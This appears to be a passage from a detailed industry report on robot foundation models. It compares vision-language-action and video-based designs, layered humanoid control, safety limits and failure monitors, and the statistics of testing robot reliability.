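The backbone first learns from images and text on the web, and in pretraining the developer adds data from many robots and tasks. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on about 400 hours of data from the type of mobile robot it planned to test, along with data from other robots, captioned images and examples such as a picture of an unmade bed labelled "pick up the pillow". Leaving out the other robots' data hurt every result, while leaving out the web data mainly hurt the handling of unfamiliar kinds of object. Web knowledge therefore seems to help a robot recognise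 things more than it helps it move, which limits the analogy with language.

Pretraining can also damage the backbone. The action expert starts with random parameters, so its early errors are large. Correcting them could overwrite what the backbone has learned about words and pictures. Many developers therefore block those corrections at the boundary between the two networks and train the backbone on movement separately, by having it predict simplified action tokens.

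When developers fine-tune a model, they make smaller adjustments so that it keeps most of what it learned before. Toyota's researchers, for instance, cut each adjustment to a fifteenth of its earlier size.

Demonstrations teach a robot to copy people, including their hesitations, and they rarely show how to recover from a robot's own mistakes. Reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts addresses these problems. Physical Intelligence used a method called RECAP to train π*0.6, an earlier model. Robots tried to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes, and people stepped in when necessary. A second network learned to estimate how well an attempt was going. An action was labeled good if it raised that estimate more than expected, and the VLA then trained on all the attempts with their labels. When the robot is working, the VLA is given the "good" label as an input so that it produces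 actions of that kind. Kadam and Parsa report that this roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks.

π0.7 extends the idea to its whole training set. Each recording carries its length, a quality score from one to five and a note of any mistakes. In operation, engineers simply ask for a fast attempt of quality five with no mistakes. The labels let the model learn from failed attempts without imitating them. When Ai and colleagues removed the labels, adding more laundry data of lower quality could make the robot worse.

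### The rival design, which predicts video

A world-action model starts from a video generator instead of a model of images and text. It learns to predict what the cameras will show next together with the movement that will cause it. One early system, UniPi, did this in two stages. It generated a video of the task being completed from a written instruction, and a second network then inferred the action leading from each frame to the next.

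General foundation models can learn a great deal about how things move from video, most of which can be recorded without a robot. A film of someone pouring water shows how the water behaves, even though it contains no joint angles. These models can also compare possible futures before acting. Cosmos Policy, for example, predicts the outcome of a movement and how good that outcome would be, so it can choose between candidate movements.

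DreamZero, a world-action model with 14 billion parameters, learned from about 500 hours of varied robot data. On unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places, it made more than twice the average progress of leading VLAs, and it adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of data. It replaces its predicted frames with real ones after every chunk, which stops errors in the imagined video from accumulating. But generating video takes a lot of compute, and DreamZero could update a robot's actions about seven times a second only after its developers made it 38 times faster. Video models are also weaker at following and reasoning about instructions.

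The two designs are converging. π0.7 is a VLA, but it can use a separate image generator to picture the scene a few seconds ahead, for example with the robot's hand already on the fridge handle. The picture shows how to grasp the handle, a detail missing from the instruction "open the fridge door". In one test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although its training data had only examples of the reverse. The generated pictures were critical to its success.

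### Toyota's test of broad training

Most claims for broad training rest on few trials. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from a group at the Toyota Research Institute, reports the most careful test of such training. "Large behavior model" is Tedrake's preferred term for any network that turns images into robot actions, including VLAs.

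The team pretrained a diffusion model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, a third of them its own and the rest from public collections, then fine-tuned copies of the model on individual tasks. For comparison, it trained specialist networks of the same design from scratch, each on the demonstrations of one task, the same ones used for fine-tuning. Any difference between the two should therefore come from the pretraining.

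The researchers ran about 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The real trials ran in random order, and the person supervising them did not know which network was in control. The supervisor matched the objects on the table to a transparent image laid over the camera view, so that every network started from the same position. Each network usually had 50 attempts at a real task under each set of conditions, and 200 at a simulated one.

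On average, the fine-tuned models did better than the specialists, by a modest margin in familiar conditions and a larger one in changed conditions. Of 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned model was clearly better on three in familiar conditions and on ten when the team changed the lighting, colours and camera positions. This matters to a maker because a customer's site will never match the laboratory exactly.

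Five harder tasks on real robots were new to the pretrained model, including coring and slicing an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle wheel. The fine-tuned model had a clearly higher success rate than the specialist on two of them and completed clearly more of the steps on four. In setting a breakfast table, it got further with 15% of the demonstrations than the specialist did with all of them. The team estimates that pretraining cuts the data a new task needs by a factor of three to five.

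With pretraining alone, the general model did no better than the specialist in any of the eight comparisons on real robots, and was clearly worse in three. The team thinks the model's small language component was part of the reason, since the model did not always follow the instruction. Fine-tuning could also make performance worse. One simulated robot that was supposed to turn a cup upside down did not move in 89 of 200 attempts after fine-tuning, although the model had done much better at this task before.

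The researchers designed the tasks to be hard enough for success rates of around 50%, so the rates are a poor guide to how reliable a product would be. They trained each network only once, and another training run might have produced different results. After the trials, they also found a scaling error in the pretraining data, although a smaller check in simulation suggests that the error, if anything, worsened the general model's performance.

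Two other limits matter more for a humanoid maker. The robots were pairs of arms fixed to a table, and the study compared trained networks only with each other. It therefore shows that broad training beats narrow training, but it didn't test broad training against the engineered systems Goldberg recommends. The blind trials and large number of attempts still make it strong evidence on the narrower question. The team warns that many robotics papers report so few attempts that their results may be noise.

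### What π0.7 does without extra training

If every job needs its own fine-tuned copy of a general model, the robot maker still has to maintain many specialized models. π0.7 is important because it appears to make this fine-tuning unnecessary for many tasks.

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with versions of the company's earlier models that had gone through reinforcement learning or fine-tuning for a single task. One unmodified π0.7 model roughly matched these specialist models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour. Its training data included recordings of the specialists at work, and performance fell when the researchers left such recordings out. Developers may therefore still need specialist models to produce training data in the laboratory, but not as products.

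The company also tested π0.7 on a robot that had never folded laundry. Nearly all the folding data came from small, light arms, but this robot had a pair of much larger industrial ones. The model folded shirts in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators, who also knew the small arms but had never folded a shirt with the large ones, succeeded in 80.6%. The model evidently did not just replay the recorded movements. With the small arms, the operators usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but the model brought the large gripper straight down, which suits the longer arms.

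Long, unfamiliar jobs were harder. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it could follow a person's spoken steps, such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used those steps to train a planner that gave the same instructions without the person. In effect, someone taught the robot a new job by talking, with no new teleoperation.

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues admit that they cannot always tell which tasks are really new, since something similar may be hidden in so large a dataset. All the robots had simple two-fingered grippers, and none had legs.

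Humanoids are a harder case because the legs, waist and arms affect one another. Kadam and Parsa describe a test on the AgiBot X2 humanoid in which a VLA designed for walking and handling together, with a learned controller beneath it, averaged 78%. A modular system without a VLA reached 64%, and a strong VLA designed for arms reached 57%. Broad training can help on a humanoid, but a maker cannot assume that a model that works on arms will beat an engineered alternative.

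### One model for many jobs

The commercial argument is that if one model can do many jobs, its development cost is spread over all of them, and a customer can give a robot a new task without waiting months for a programmer. Figure uses a single set of network weights for picking up objects, opening drawers and handing things to another robot. Google DeepMind has moved skills between two kinds of two-armed robot and the Apollo humanoid.

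An improvement can also reach every robot in a fleet through a software update. Tedrake describes a cycle in which better robots win more customers, more robots at work record more data, and the data makes the robots better. But he told Automated that deployment on this scale is still ahead, and that "the field has to earn that". A fault in a shared model also reaches every robot that runs it. Toyota's motionless cup-turning robot shows that further training can spoil a skill the model already had, so a maker would have to retest its robots on their old jobs after each update.

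The argument implies a risk for companies that specialise in hardware. Tedrake says humanoid hardware has become surprisingly easy to obtain and that Chinese manufacturers can build very capable machines cheaply. If every company can buy a similar body, customers will choose between them based on what the robots can do. A maker without a general model might then earn only a thin margin on hardware while another company profits from the software.

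That outcome is possible, but a maker can avoid it without training its own model. NVIDIA publishes the weights of its GR00T models for humanoids, and the latest version is licensed for commercial use. Some small VLAs need only a single consumer graphics chip. Competitors can adopt the same models, though, so a maker that relies on them needs some other advantage, such as better hands, a trusted service team or data from its customers' sites.

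### Is the VLA design sound?

Frank Park expects VLAs to fail because of their design, not the amount of data. If he is right, a company could spend years scaling up the wrong kind of network.

His doubt is reasonable because a VLA's backbone learned from pictures and text, which contain little information about mass, friction or force. The model learns physics directly only from recordings of robot movements, and these often include positions but not forces. VLAs can also be brittle. Kadam and Parsa cite tests in which two well-known models that scored above 90% on a standard simulated benchmark fell to zero when the objects were moved slightly from their usual places.

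Defenders can answer that a network may learn to act well without any explicit physics. Tedrake says that success in machine learning has run "far ahead" of theory, and that few researchers expected training on simulated steps and bumps to produce robots that could walk over almost anything. But the walking networks practised in a simulator with physics built in, and a VLA trained on demonstrations has no such simulator. π0.7 changed its grip on the larger arms, which is better evidence because it suggests that a VLA can adapt a movement to a different body. It does not show that the model can judge an unfamiliar weight or a slippery surface.

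A practical reply is to have another part of the system control force. Toyota's arms ran an impedance controller beneath the learned model, so the model set where the hands should go and the controller made them yield on contact. This works for many tasks, though engineers still have to choose a stiffness for each one.

Under Tedrake's broader definition, a company could still build on foundation models if VLAs reach a limit. It could replace the image-and-text backbone with a video model and keep its robots, its operators and most of its recordings. Tedrake already prefers video models for tasks that require a longer memory. Building on foundation models is therefore less risky than relying on VLAs alone. This may not satisfy Park, because video shows how objects move, but a safe grip on a glass can look the same as one tight enough to break it.

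## The case for combining the two

The robots in Toyota's test already combined a learned model with an engineered force controller. Supporters of a combined design extend this approach to the whole robot, choosing a method for each layer of the software and using a general model only where proven control falls short. In a kitchen robot, for example, a general model might decide what to pick up while a well-tested controller keeps the robot upright.

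### Figure's three layers

Helix 02, the system behind Figure's dishwasher video, shows how such layers work together. The top layer takes in the scene and an instruction such as "carry the bowls to the counter", and outputs a latent, a list of numbers that represents the goal. Engineers cannot read a latent like a sentence, because its numbers acquired their meaning during training. According to Figure, the top layer does not plan footsteps or coordinate the arms and legs.

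The middle layer receives the latent together with images from the head and palms, fingertip forces and joint angles. It computes a target for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers. The bottom layer, the balance network with ten million parameters, turns those targets into motor commands using only the state of the joints and the motion of the body. It can correct the posture without camera images if a foot lands on a dropped spoon, but the middle layer has to tighten the grip if a bowl starts to slip.

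Each layer's update rate depends on how quickly things can go wrong at its level. In the pendulum model, a balance error doubles every 0.21 seconds. The top layer of the first Helix updated about eight times a second, so such an error would grow by half between updates. It would grow by less than 2% in the five milliseconds between updates of the middle layer.

A robot must react even faster when it touches something. Suppose a hand's target position moves into a rigid shelf at half a metre per second, and the arm's stiffness is set to 5,000 newtons per metre. The force then rises by 2.5 newtons every millisecond. A controller that runs 1,000 times a second can react when the force reaches 2.5 newtons. At 200 times a second, it can react at 12.5 newtons, and at eight times a second, it can't react until the force reaches about 300 newtons.

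A large network cannot run that fast on a robot's computer. The first Helix had seven billion parameters in its top layer and 80 million in the layer below, according to Figure. The top layer has to be large to interpret unfamiliar scenes and sentences. It can run slowly because a goal usually lasts for seconds. In the dishwasher video, the robot carried out 61 actions in four minutes, or about one every four seconds.

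All three layers of Helix 02 are trained networks, while the layers in Digit's earlier walking control consisted of equations. Dividing the software into layers is therefore a separate choice from writing a layer by hand, and Helix 02 is evidence only for using layers. The Carnegie Mellon thesis *Scalable Sim to Real Learning for General Purpose Humanoid Skills* also argues for reusable learned layers, calling the path to useful humanoids "cumulative rather than monolithic".

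### A general model that calls engineered skills

Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind's planning model, can direct skills that engineers wrote by hand. The model outputs only text, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, so a developer gives it a list of functions to call, such as one for walking to a named place and one for grasping an object at a given point. It returns the name of a function and the values to fill in. The robot's own software runs the function, and the model checks the result on video before choosing the next one.

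Hansen and Xu demonstrated this with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The model called Spot's existing functions for navigation and arm movement, and the robot fetched popcorn on request. The model can also plan the next step while the robot carries out the current one, which avoids a pause.

A company such as Agility could replace its script with this kind of planner. When a step fails, a general model may find a sensible way to recover that nobody scripted. The list of functions can also include VLAs. In the previous generation of the system, the planner gave its VLA a sentence for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025). A maker could therefore keep its tested walking function, use a VLA to fold cloth, and replace one skill at a time as better ones appear.

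The planner must also detect whether each skill has worked, and it is not yet very good at this. Hansen and Xu tested whether it could place video frames in one of five bands, from just started to nearly finished. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, while random guessing would score 20% if the bands were equally common. It did better at finding the moment when something happened, with 91.3% accuracy, but its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. Their example is when to stop pouring coffee. If the pot pours 30 millilitres a second, an error of that size is enough to overfill a cup. A sensor that weighs the cup would work better, so the engineered skill should handle precise stopping points.

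### A learned policy inside hard limits

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can output a target on the far side of a shelf, or one that would drive the hand into a person. To keep the robot from acting on such targets, engineers can put a short program between the VLA and the motors to check every target against fixed limits.

The program can move any target outside a permitted workspace back to the boundary. It can limit speed by restricting how far the target moves between updates. At 200 updates a second, a limit of half a metre per second allows 2.5 millimetres per update. It can also limit force by keeping the target close to the hand. By the impedance equation, with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, keeping the target within ten centimetres of the hand limits the hand's steady push to 20 newtons.

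These limits apply whatever the network outputs, although that does not settle their legal standing. Google DeepMind (2026) recommends a layered approach to safety in the model card for a vision-language-action (VLA) model that runs on the robot. A reasoning model judges whether instructions are safe, low-level controllers handle collisions, balance and force, and the hardware has its own safety functions.

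Fixed limits are crude, however. A push of 20 newtons is harmless against a heavy box but can knock over a glass. Altering a target can also spoil a sensible plan. If a VLA sends the hand around a vase and the program pulls part of that path back inside the boundary, the arm may hit the vase. Legs need looser limits than arms, because a humanoid recovering from a shove has to swing a foot forward quickly, and a low speed limit could make it fall.

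General models can add protection that depends on the situation. Hansen and Xu report that the planner stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work only when the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says its models' response to people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The same page compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice may cover the holes in another. This works only if the safeguards don't all fail under the same conditions. A dirty camera could mislead both a VLA and a planner that uses the same images, but a force limit based on joint sensors would still work.

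### A monitor that calls for help

A hard limit takes effect only when the robot reaches it. A monitor can detect trouble earlier, while the robot can still pause or hand over to a person. *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) added a monitor to π0, an early VLA from Physical Intelligence, without changing the model itself.

The researchers recorded numbers inside the network, just before it computed a movement, during runs that went well. From these they calculated an average, μ, and a table of how the numbers normally vary, Σ. While the robot works, the monitor measures how far the current numbers, z, are from the average:

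distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

For a single number, the distance is its difference from the average, divided by the standard deviation. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 is at a distance of 3. The full formula covers many numbers at once and accounts for those that normally rise and fall together. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the robot pauses.

Lyu and colleagues tested the monitor on a UR5, an industrial arm, by telling it to move an object they had placed out of reach. No trial could succeed, so the test measured only how the arm failed. Without the monitor, the arm kept going until its built-in safety system triggered a protective stop in all 20 trials. With the monitor, this happened in 4 of 20 trials, and the arm paused earlier in the other 16. An early pause is easier to recover from than a protective stop, but it still leaves the task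 unfinished.

A larger test in simulation better shows what a maker could expect. The robot succeeded in 341 of 600 attempts and failed in 259. The monitor flagged 156 of the failures and only three of the successes. It caught all 65 cases the researchers classed as unsafe, but it missed 103 failures. If a person had stepped in at every alarm, they would have done so in more than a quarter of the attempts, and about one attempt in six would still have failed without warning.

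The monitor's accuracy also varied greatly between sets of tasks. When a failed attempt was compared with a successful one, the monitor correctly gave the failed attempt the higher score 98% of the time on one set of simulated tasks, but only 56% on another and 91% on the real arm. Random scoring would be right 50% of the time. A maker would have to test such a monitor on each new job before relying on it.

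SentryVLA also includes a method for preventing failures. π0 starts from random noise, so it can generate ten different movements for the same situation. A small network estimates how far each movement departs from what a human expert would do, and the robot uses the one with the lowest estimate. This raised the average success rate across normal and altered conditions from 46% to 68% on one real task and from 43% to 67% on another. Generating ten movements instead of one increased the computing time for each decision from 121 to 231 milliseconds.

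None of these tests involved a humanoid. Unlike an arm with a fixed base, a humanoid falls over if it freezes in mid-step, so its monitor should stop the upper layers and leave the balance controller running. This is a good reason to keep the balance controller separate from the upper layers. A person can also take over more easily if human commands enter the system at the same point as the model's, as they did on Atlas. Kadam and Parsa describe a balance network called SONIC that can follow either a VLA or a person wearing a virtual-reality headset.

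A planner could sometimes ask for help before the robot starts. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether a planner can tell if a task is possible, refuse an unsafe action and call a person when it is uncertain. A planner that recognised when an object was out of reach would have avoided every stop in the UR5 trials.

### What the boundaries cost

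A boundary between layers limits what information can pass between them. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (Gu, 2026) describes an example from a humanoid with a learned planner above a learned controller. Many walking controllers accept only a speed and a direction. At low speed, such a controller may step on the spot, overshoot or ignore a small command, and an error of a few centimetres can leave a door handle out of reach. Gu's controller instead accepted a landing position for each foot, and it brought the torso closer to its target in a ten-trial comparison.

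A hand-built interface can also rule out useful movements. Figure's robot closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. A planner that could send only hand positions and a walking speed could not command either movement.

Kadam and Parsa cite LeVERB, a layered humanoid system whose developers argue that fixed interfaces restrict humanoids to slow tasks. LeVERB instead passes learned latents to its balance controller. It succeeded in 58.5% of attempts on a benchmark of more than 150 tasks, 7.8 times the rate of a simple layered design (about 7.5%). Both systems had layers, so the type of interface probably explains much of the gap.

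Other researchers have tried to make the interface carry more information. *Before the Body Moves* (2026) presents a learned code that includes hints about upcoming contacts and shifts in balance. *HWAM* (2026) addresses the gap between the movement a high-level model commands and what the body then does, by training the model to predict the body's resulting state as well. With learned codes, however, engineers can no longer read the messages between layers when they look for a fault.

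Layers trained separately may also work together poorly. When Gu improved the planner by trial and error in simulation while keeping the controller fixed, the planner could compensate for the controller's lag with exaggerated hand commands. This made movements jerky when contact changed suddenly. Training both together reduced hand orientation errors by up to half.

Training the controller jointly with the planner weakens one of the main arguments for a combined design, which is the controller's proven record. Once engineers retrain the controller to suit a new planner, that record is weaker evidence of how it will perform. A maker must either leave the controller unchanged and accept that it suits the planner less well, or test it again after each change.

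Gu's real-robot results show that a good division into layers does not make a humanoid reliable. The system succeeded in more than 90% of simulated attempts. In 20 attempts at each task on a real Booster T1 humanoid, it succeeded 70% of the time at picking up a box, 50% at carrying one to another table and 75% at going through a door. In these trials, motion-capture cameras or printed markers gave the robot the positions of objects. Failures came from both layers, mainly when the robot tripped or missed its grasp.

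A company that combines the two approaches also has to pay for engineers who understand dynamics and contact and engineers who can train large models. Preferably, some of them would understand both, because a fault in one layer may show up in another. The company can get some of the parts from others. NVIDIA's latest GR00T release, for instance, documents whole-body control based on SONIC. But if a robot drops a box, the company would still have to find out whether the planner, the controller or the connection between them was at fault.

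Older control methods can also help train the newer models. Gu used scripted planners to expand 50 demonstrations by human operators into 1,000, and used the pendulum model to generate the steps that the walking network learned to imitate. Hand-written control can therefore help a maker even if none of it runs on the finished robot.

### The end-to-end objection

Advocates of end-to-end learning prefer to train one network that controls the joints directly from the instruction and sensor readings. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SENTINEL* that separating language from movement leaves the two poorly aligned. For example, the word "carefully" in "carry the full bowl carefully" is lost if the controller accepts only a walking speed and hand positions. With a single network, training can adjust every part at once, and engineers do not have to guess which details the lower layers will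 need.

*WholeBodyVLA* (2025) makes a related objection to planners that call walking and handling as separate skills. After walking, the robot is often off balance or somewhere it cannot do the job. The history of Atlas also somewhat supports the end-to-end view, since a trained network replaced the robot's hand-written balance equations.

Yet the systems that best support this view still depend on other controllers. The network built by Wang and colleagues converts language and joint readings directly into low-level actions, but a separate whole-body controller generated its training data in simulation, and the researchers added a small correcting network for use on the real robot. The main network also can't take camera images directly, because inputs other than language and joint readings must first be converted to text. *HAF-VLA* (2026) generates whole-body movements from images and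 language, but it passes them to a low-level controller specific to the robot. WholeBodyVLA, which did best in the AgiBot X2 test, is also layered.

The two sides also agree more than the term "end-to-end" suggests. Figure calls Helix 02 "a single neural system" even though it has three layers that run at different speeds. Much of the disagreement is about where to divide the layers and whether to train them together. The case for a separate fast layer is strong as long as large models run too slowly to control balance and contact. Hand-written planning and narrow interfaces are harder to defend, because they limit what the robot can do and learned versions have already done better in some tests.

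A maker that adopts end-to-end learning can still keep some engineered protection. Even if a network maps camera images directly to joint targets, a simple program between the network and the motors can limit force and speed.

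## How reliable learned models are in tests

With either design, the robot has to finish its work often enough that nobody needs to stand beside it. A success rate that sounds high can still fall well short of that.

### The arithmetic of small failures

The Decoder counted 61 consecutive actions in Figure's dishwasher video. If a robot succeeds at each action with probability p, and failures are independent, it completes the chain with probability p⁶¹. That is 54% when p is 99%, and 94% when p is 99.9%. To complete 99 chains in 100, the robot could fail only about once in 6,000 actions.

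A robot can fail more often and still finish its task if it reliably recovers from its failures. Suppose a robot fails at 1% of its actions but notices and repairs nine in ten of these failures. Only 0.1% of its actions then end the task, so it completes the chain 94% of the time.

Factory jobs are usually shorter, but they repeat all day. A station with a 76-second cycle runs about 379 cycles in an eight-hour shift, so a 98% success rate means seven or eight failures per shift. At 99.9%, there would be about one failure every two or three shifts.

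To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a maker needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A robot with a true success rate of 99.9% has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of completing that many without failing. At 76 seconds each, the trials would take 63 hours. If the robot fails once, the maker needs about 4,700 trials in total.

Research tests are far smaller. *ElegantVLA* (2026), for example, reports ten real-robot trials per task. Ten successes out of ten would show only that the true success rate is at least 74%, and 20 out of 20 would show at least 86%. Gu's humanoid picked up a box in 14 of 20 attempts, which is consistent with any true rate from about 46% to 88%.

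### When failures are not independent

Learned models' failures on real robots tend to cluster in particular scenes. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark on real robots, had each model attempt the same scenes three times. One model erased a whiteboard in eight of nine attempts across three scenes, but in none of six attempts across the other two. Its 53% average is far from its success rate in either group. The model's overall score also varied between runs on the same tasks and scenes, from 46% in the first to 34% and 36% in the next two.

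When failures cluster, a long chain of actions can be more likely to succeed than the simple calculation suggests. If all the failures fell in the same 1% of runs, the robot would complete 99% of its chains instead of 54%. But clustering also makes the average less useful to a factory as a forecast. Seven failures in a shift might be scattered, or they might come one after another because somebody moved a bin, in which case the robot will keep failing until somebody moves it back.

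Clustering also reduces what a test can prove. Statisticians often estimate the loss with this formula:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of trials and m is the number at each set-up, meaning one arrangement of objects, lighting and so on. The correlation ρ is 0 if attempts at the same set-up are unrelated and 1 if they always end the same way. If a maker runs 3,000 trials, 50 at each of 60 set-ups, and ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 508 independent trials. Even without a failure, they would show a success rate of about 99.4%, rather than the 99.9% that 3,000 independent trials would show.

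### One model, several success rates

The choice of set-ups can change a result by more than the choice of model. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) studied this in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), using LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that many developers use to compare VLAs. Scores on LIBERO are now close to the maximum. *TurboVLA* (2026), for instance, reports 1,952 successes in 2,000 trials.

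Part of the reason is that the test closely resembles the training data. In one group of ten tasks, the arm has to pick up a named object. In six of those tasks, the object is in the same place in all 50 standard starting positions, within a millimetre of where it was in the training demonstrations.

Ide and colleagues moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres. Since this could make a task impossible, they kept only the 27 of 50 placements at which a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time. A buyer comparing success rates at the standard positions would have thought the models X-VLA (97.8%) and π0.5 (98.2%) equally good, but at the new positions X-VLA fell to 22.1% and π0.5 only to 89.5%. In one task, X-VLA succeeded in every attempt at the standard position and failed in every attempt when the object was moved eight centimetres.

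Such a difference between training conditions and conditions in use is called distribution shift. Earlier studies had also found that models' performance drops sharply when objects are moved. The AIST study adds evidence that another model could still do the task, so the failure was not caused by an impossible placement.

Success also depends on how many actions a model carries out before it takes in new camera images. With its released setting of 50 actions, π0.5 succeeded in 85.7% of attempts at the standard positions and 40.2% at the new ones. With ten actions, the rates rose to 98.2% and 89.5% without any retraining. On LIBERO's longest tasks, however, X-VLA's success rate fell from 91.0% to 58.2% when it carried out five actions at a time instead of 30. The wording of the instruction had a large effect on a few models. Adding two irrelevant words to the end lowered one small model's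 success rate by 76 percentage points, while the rates of most others barely changed.

The most worrying result for a maker is that fine-tuning can reduce a model's success at new positions. When Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on three tasks in seven ways, this happened in all 21 cases. In one task the model still succeeded every time at the standard positions, but its success elsewhere fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. The loss was smaller, averaging 6.6 points, when they trained on the human demonstrations supplied with the benchmark. A robot fine-tuned for one customer's shelves could therefore pass its acceptance test but cope less well than before when someone rearranges them.

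All these trials ran in simulation, and the researchers moved only one object at a time. The losses may differ in size on a real humanoid, but a maker can easily run the same check by moving objects before each test.

### Tests on real robots

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four models on a cheap table-top arm with imprecise motors. They fine-tuned each model on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks, then gave it 20 attempts per task. π0.5 succeeded in 56% of its attempts and Wall-X, another VLA, in 51%. SmolVLA, a smaller VLA, succeeded in 33%, about the same as ACT, a network with no general pretraining.

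Success depended more on the task than on the model. All four models moved a pen from left to right in at least 70% of attempts, but none succeeded more than 10% of the time when told to put a pink block on a plate and remove the others. The models differed most at packing several snacks into a box, where π0.5 succeeded in 55% of attempts and ACT in 10%.

Yu and Qiu also recorded how the attempts failed, and a single failure could show several problems. For every model, unstable grasps and repeated movements without progress each appeared in more than 90% of failures. The models differed more in how often they lost track of the task, for example by carrying on as if they were holding an object they had failed to grasp. This happened in 98% of ACT's failures but only 46% of π0.5's. Broad training seems to have improved the arm's ability to keep track of the task more than its grip.

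π0.5 recovered from 8 of 26 mistakes that gave it a chance to do so, and ACT from 2 of 31. At π0.5's recovery rate, a robot that failed at 1% of its actions would complete the 61-action chain about 65% of the time, compared with 54% if it never recovered.

In *LM-X*, Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared their model of the same name, which estimates its own progress and uncertainty as it works, with NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. They fine-tuned each model on the same 500 to 1,200 demonstrations per task, then tested it on seven tasks across four robots, including humanoids, with 20 trials per task. LM-X succeeded in 73.5% of trials, GR00T in 50.7% and π0.5 in 36.4%.

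The researchers class two of the four robots, Astribot S1 and Tianji-Marvin, as humanoids. The other two were a fixed pair of arms and a two-armed robot on wheels. None of the seven tasks required walking, so the results apply to how a humanoid uses its hands but not to how it keeps its balance.

LM-X's largest lead was in sorting tableware by colour, with a success rate of 90% against GR00T's 20%. GR00T did better than LM-X at placing a roll of tape, and π0.5 did best at inserting four batteries in a row, at 50% against LM-X's 40%. If the four insertions were independent, LM-X's 40% would imply a success rate of about 80% per battery.

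Several of the researchers work for Humanoid Robot (Shanghai), which makes the wheeled robot, and they chose the tasks. They tested one trained version of each model and gave no confidence intervals. With 20 trials per task, one attempt changes the score by five points, so the ranking on any one task could easily change. The overall lead of 23 points over GR00T is less likely to be due to chance.

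A test in Montreal shows how a model can fail before its general ability becomes the limit. In *Experimental Insights from a Real-World UR5 Platform*, Hochedel and Lalonde (2026) tried to transfer OpenVLA, an older open model, to a single industrial arm. Without fine-tuning, the arm moved in one direction and then stalled, and moving the objects made no visible difference. After they fine-tuned the model on small sets of 30 to 120 demonstrations, its training accuracy soon reached 100%, but training looked much the same when they replaced the camera images with black ones. The model had evidently learned to match the recordings without using the images.

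A newer version, OpenVLA-OFT, made sensible predictions from recorded images but drifted off course when it had to continue from its own earlier predictions. A much simpler imitation network trained on the same data stayed closer to the intended path. Hochedel and Lalonde attributed much of the problem to mismatches in coordinates, timing and image processing between the data, the model and the robot. They reported no success rates, and stronger models exist, so their study is a poor guide to how well VLAs can work, but it does show that good results on recorded data are weak evidence that a robot will work.

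In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) at Siemens used two robot arms in a factory to put a transparent bag, containing a manual and a cable, into a partly filled box. They recorded 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours' worth, and fine-tuned π0.5 on them in several rounds. They also fixed the box and the bin in place and controlled the lighting.

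In the final runs, the arms had to empty a bin of 30 bags, with a minute for each bag. The success rates "did not meet expectations". In 65% of the failures, some of the bag's contents remained on top of the product, where they would stop the box from closing. In 23%, the arm picked up more than one bag. The engineers traced many failures to cameras with a poor view, which a better model alone would not fix. They had also dropped a useful step, shaking the bag to settle its contents, partly because the model had no memory to track repeated movements.

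### Which tasks had reached production

These tests cover only a few tasks. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated a wider range of 14 tasks for the research organisation Epoch AI in February 2026. For each task, they considered the robot that did it best, humanoid or not.

| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking and placing items of varying weight and fragility; underwater inspection |
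| Pilot deployment | Transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects precisely; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research stage | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

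Warehouse picking was the only task in production that involved handling objects. The examples were Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a machine that unloads boxes. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

Figure's humanoid came closest in a factory-style job. It sorted packages for an hour in an uncut video, with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but took about four times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain knew of no real deployment and rated the task "validated in lab".

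Newer results strengthen the case for general models in repetitive work. In April 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1* reported an average success rate of 99% on selected tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones, after about an hour of robot data for each. The company's previous model averaged 64%, and a version without pretraining averaged 19%. The new model packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without human intervention, and folded 86 T-shirts in a row.

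If all of those attempts succeeded, the blocks alone would support a success rate of at least 99.8%, while the T-shirts would support only about 97%. Both figures assume the company did not choose its best runs. Generalist says that not every task it tried reached 99%, and that some jobs would need a higher rate. Still, an average of 99% after an hour of data is a large improvement on the level Yu and Qiu measured.

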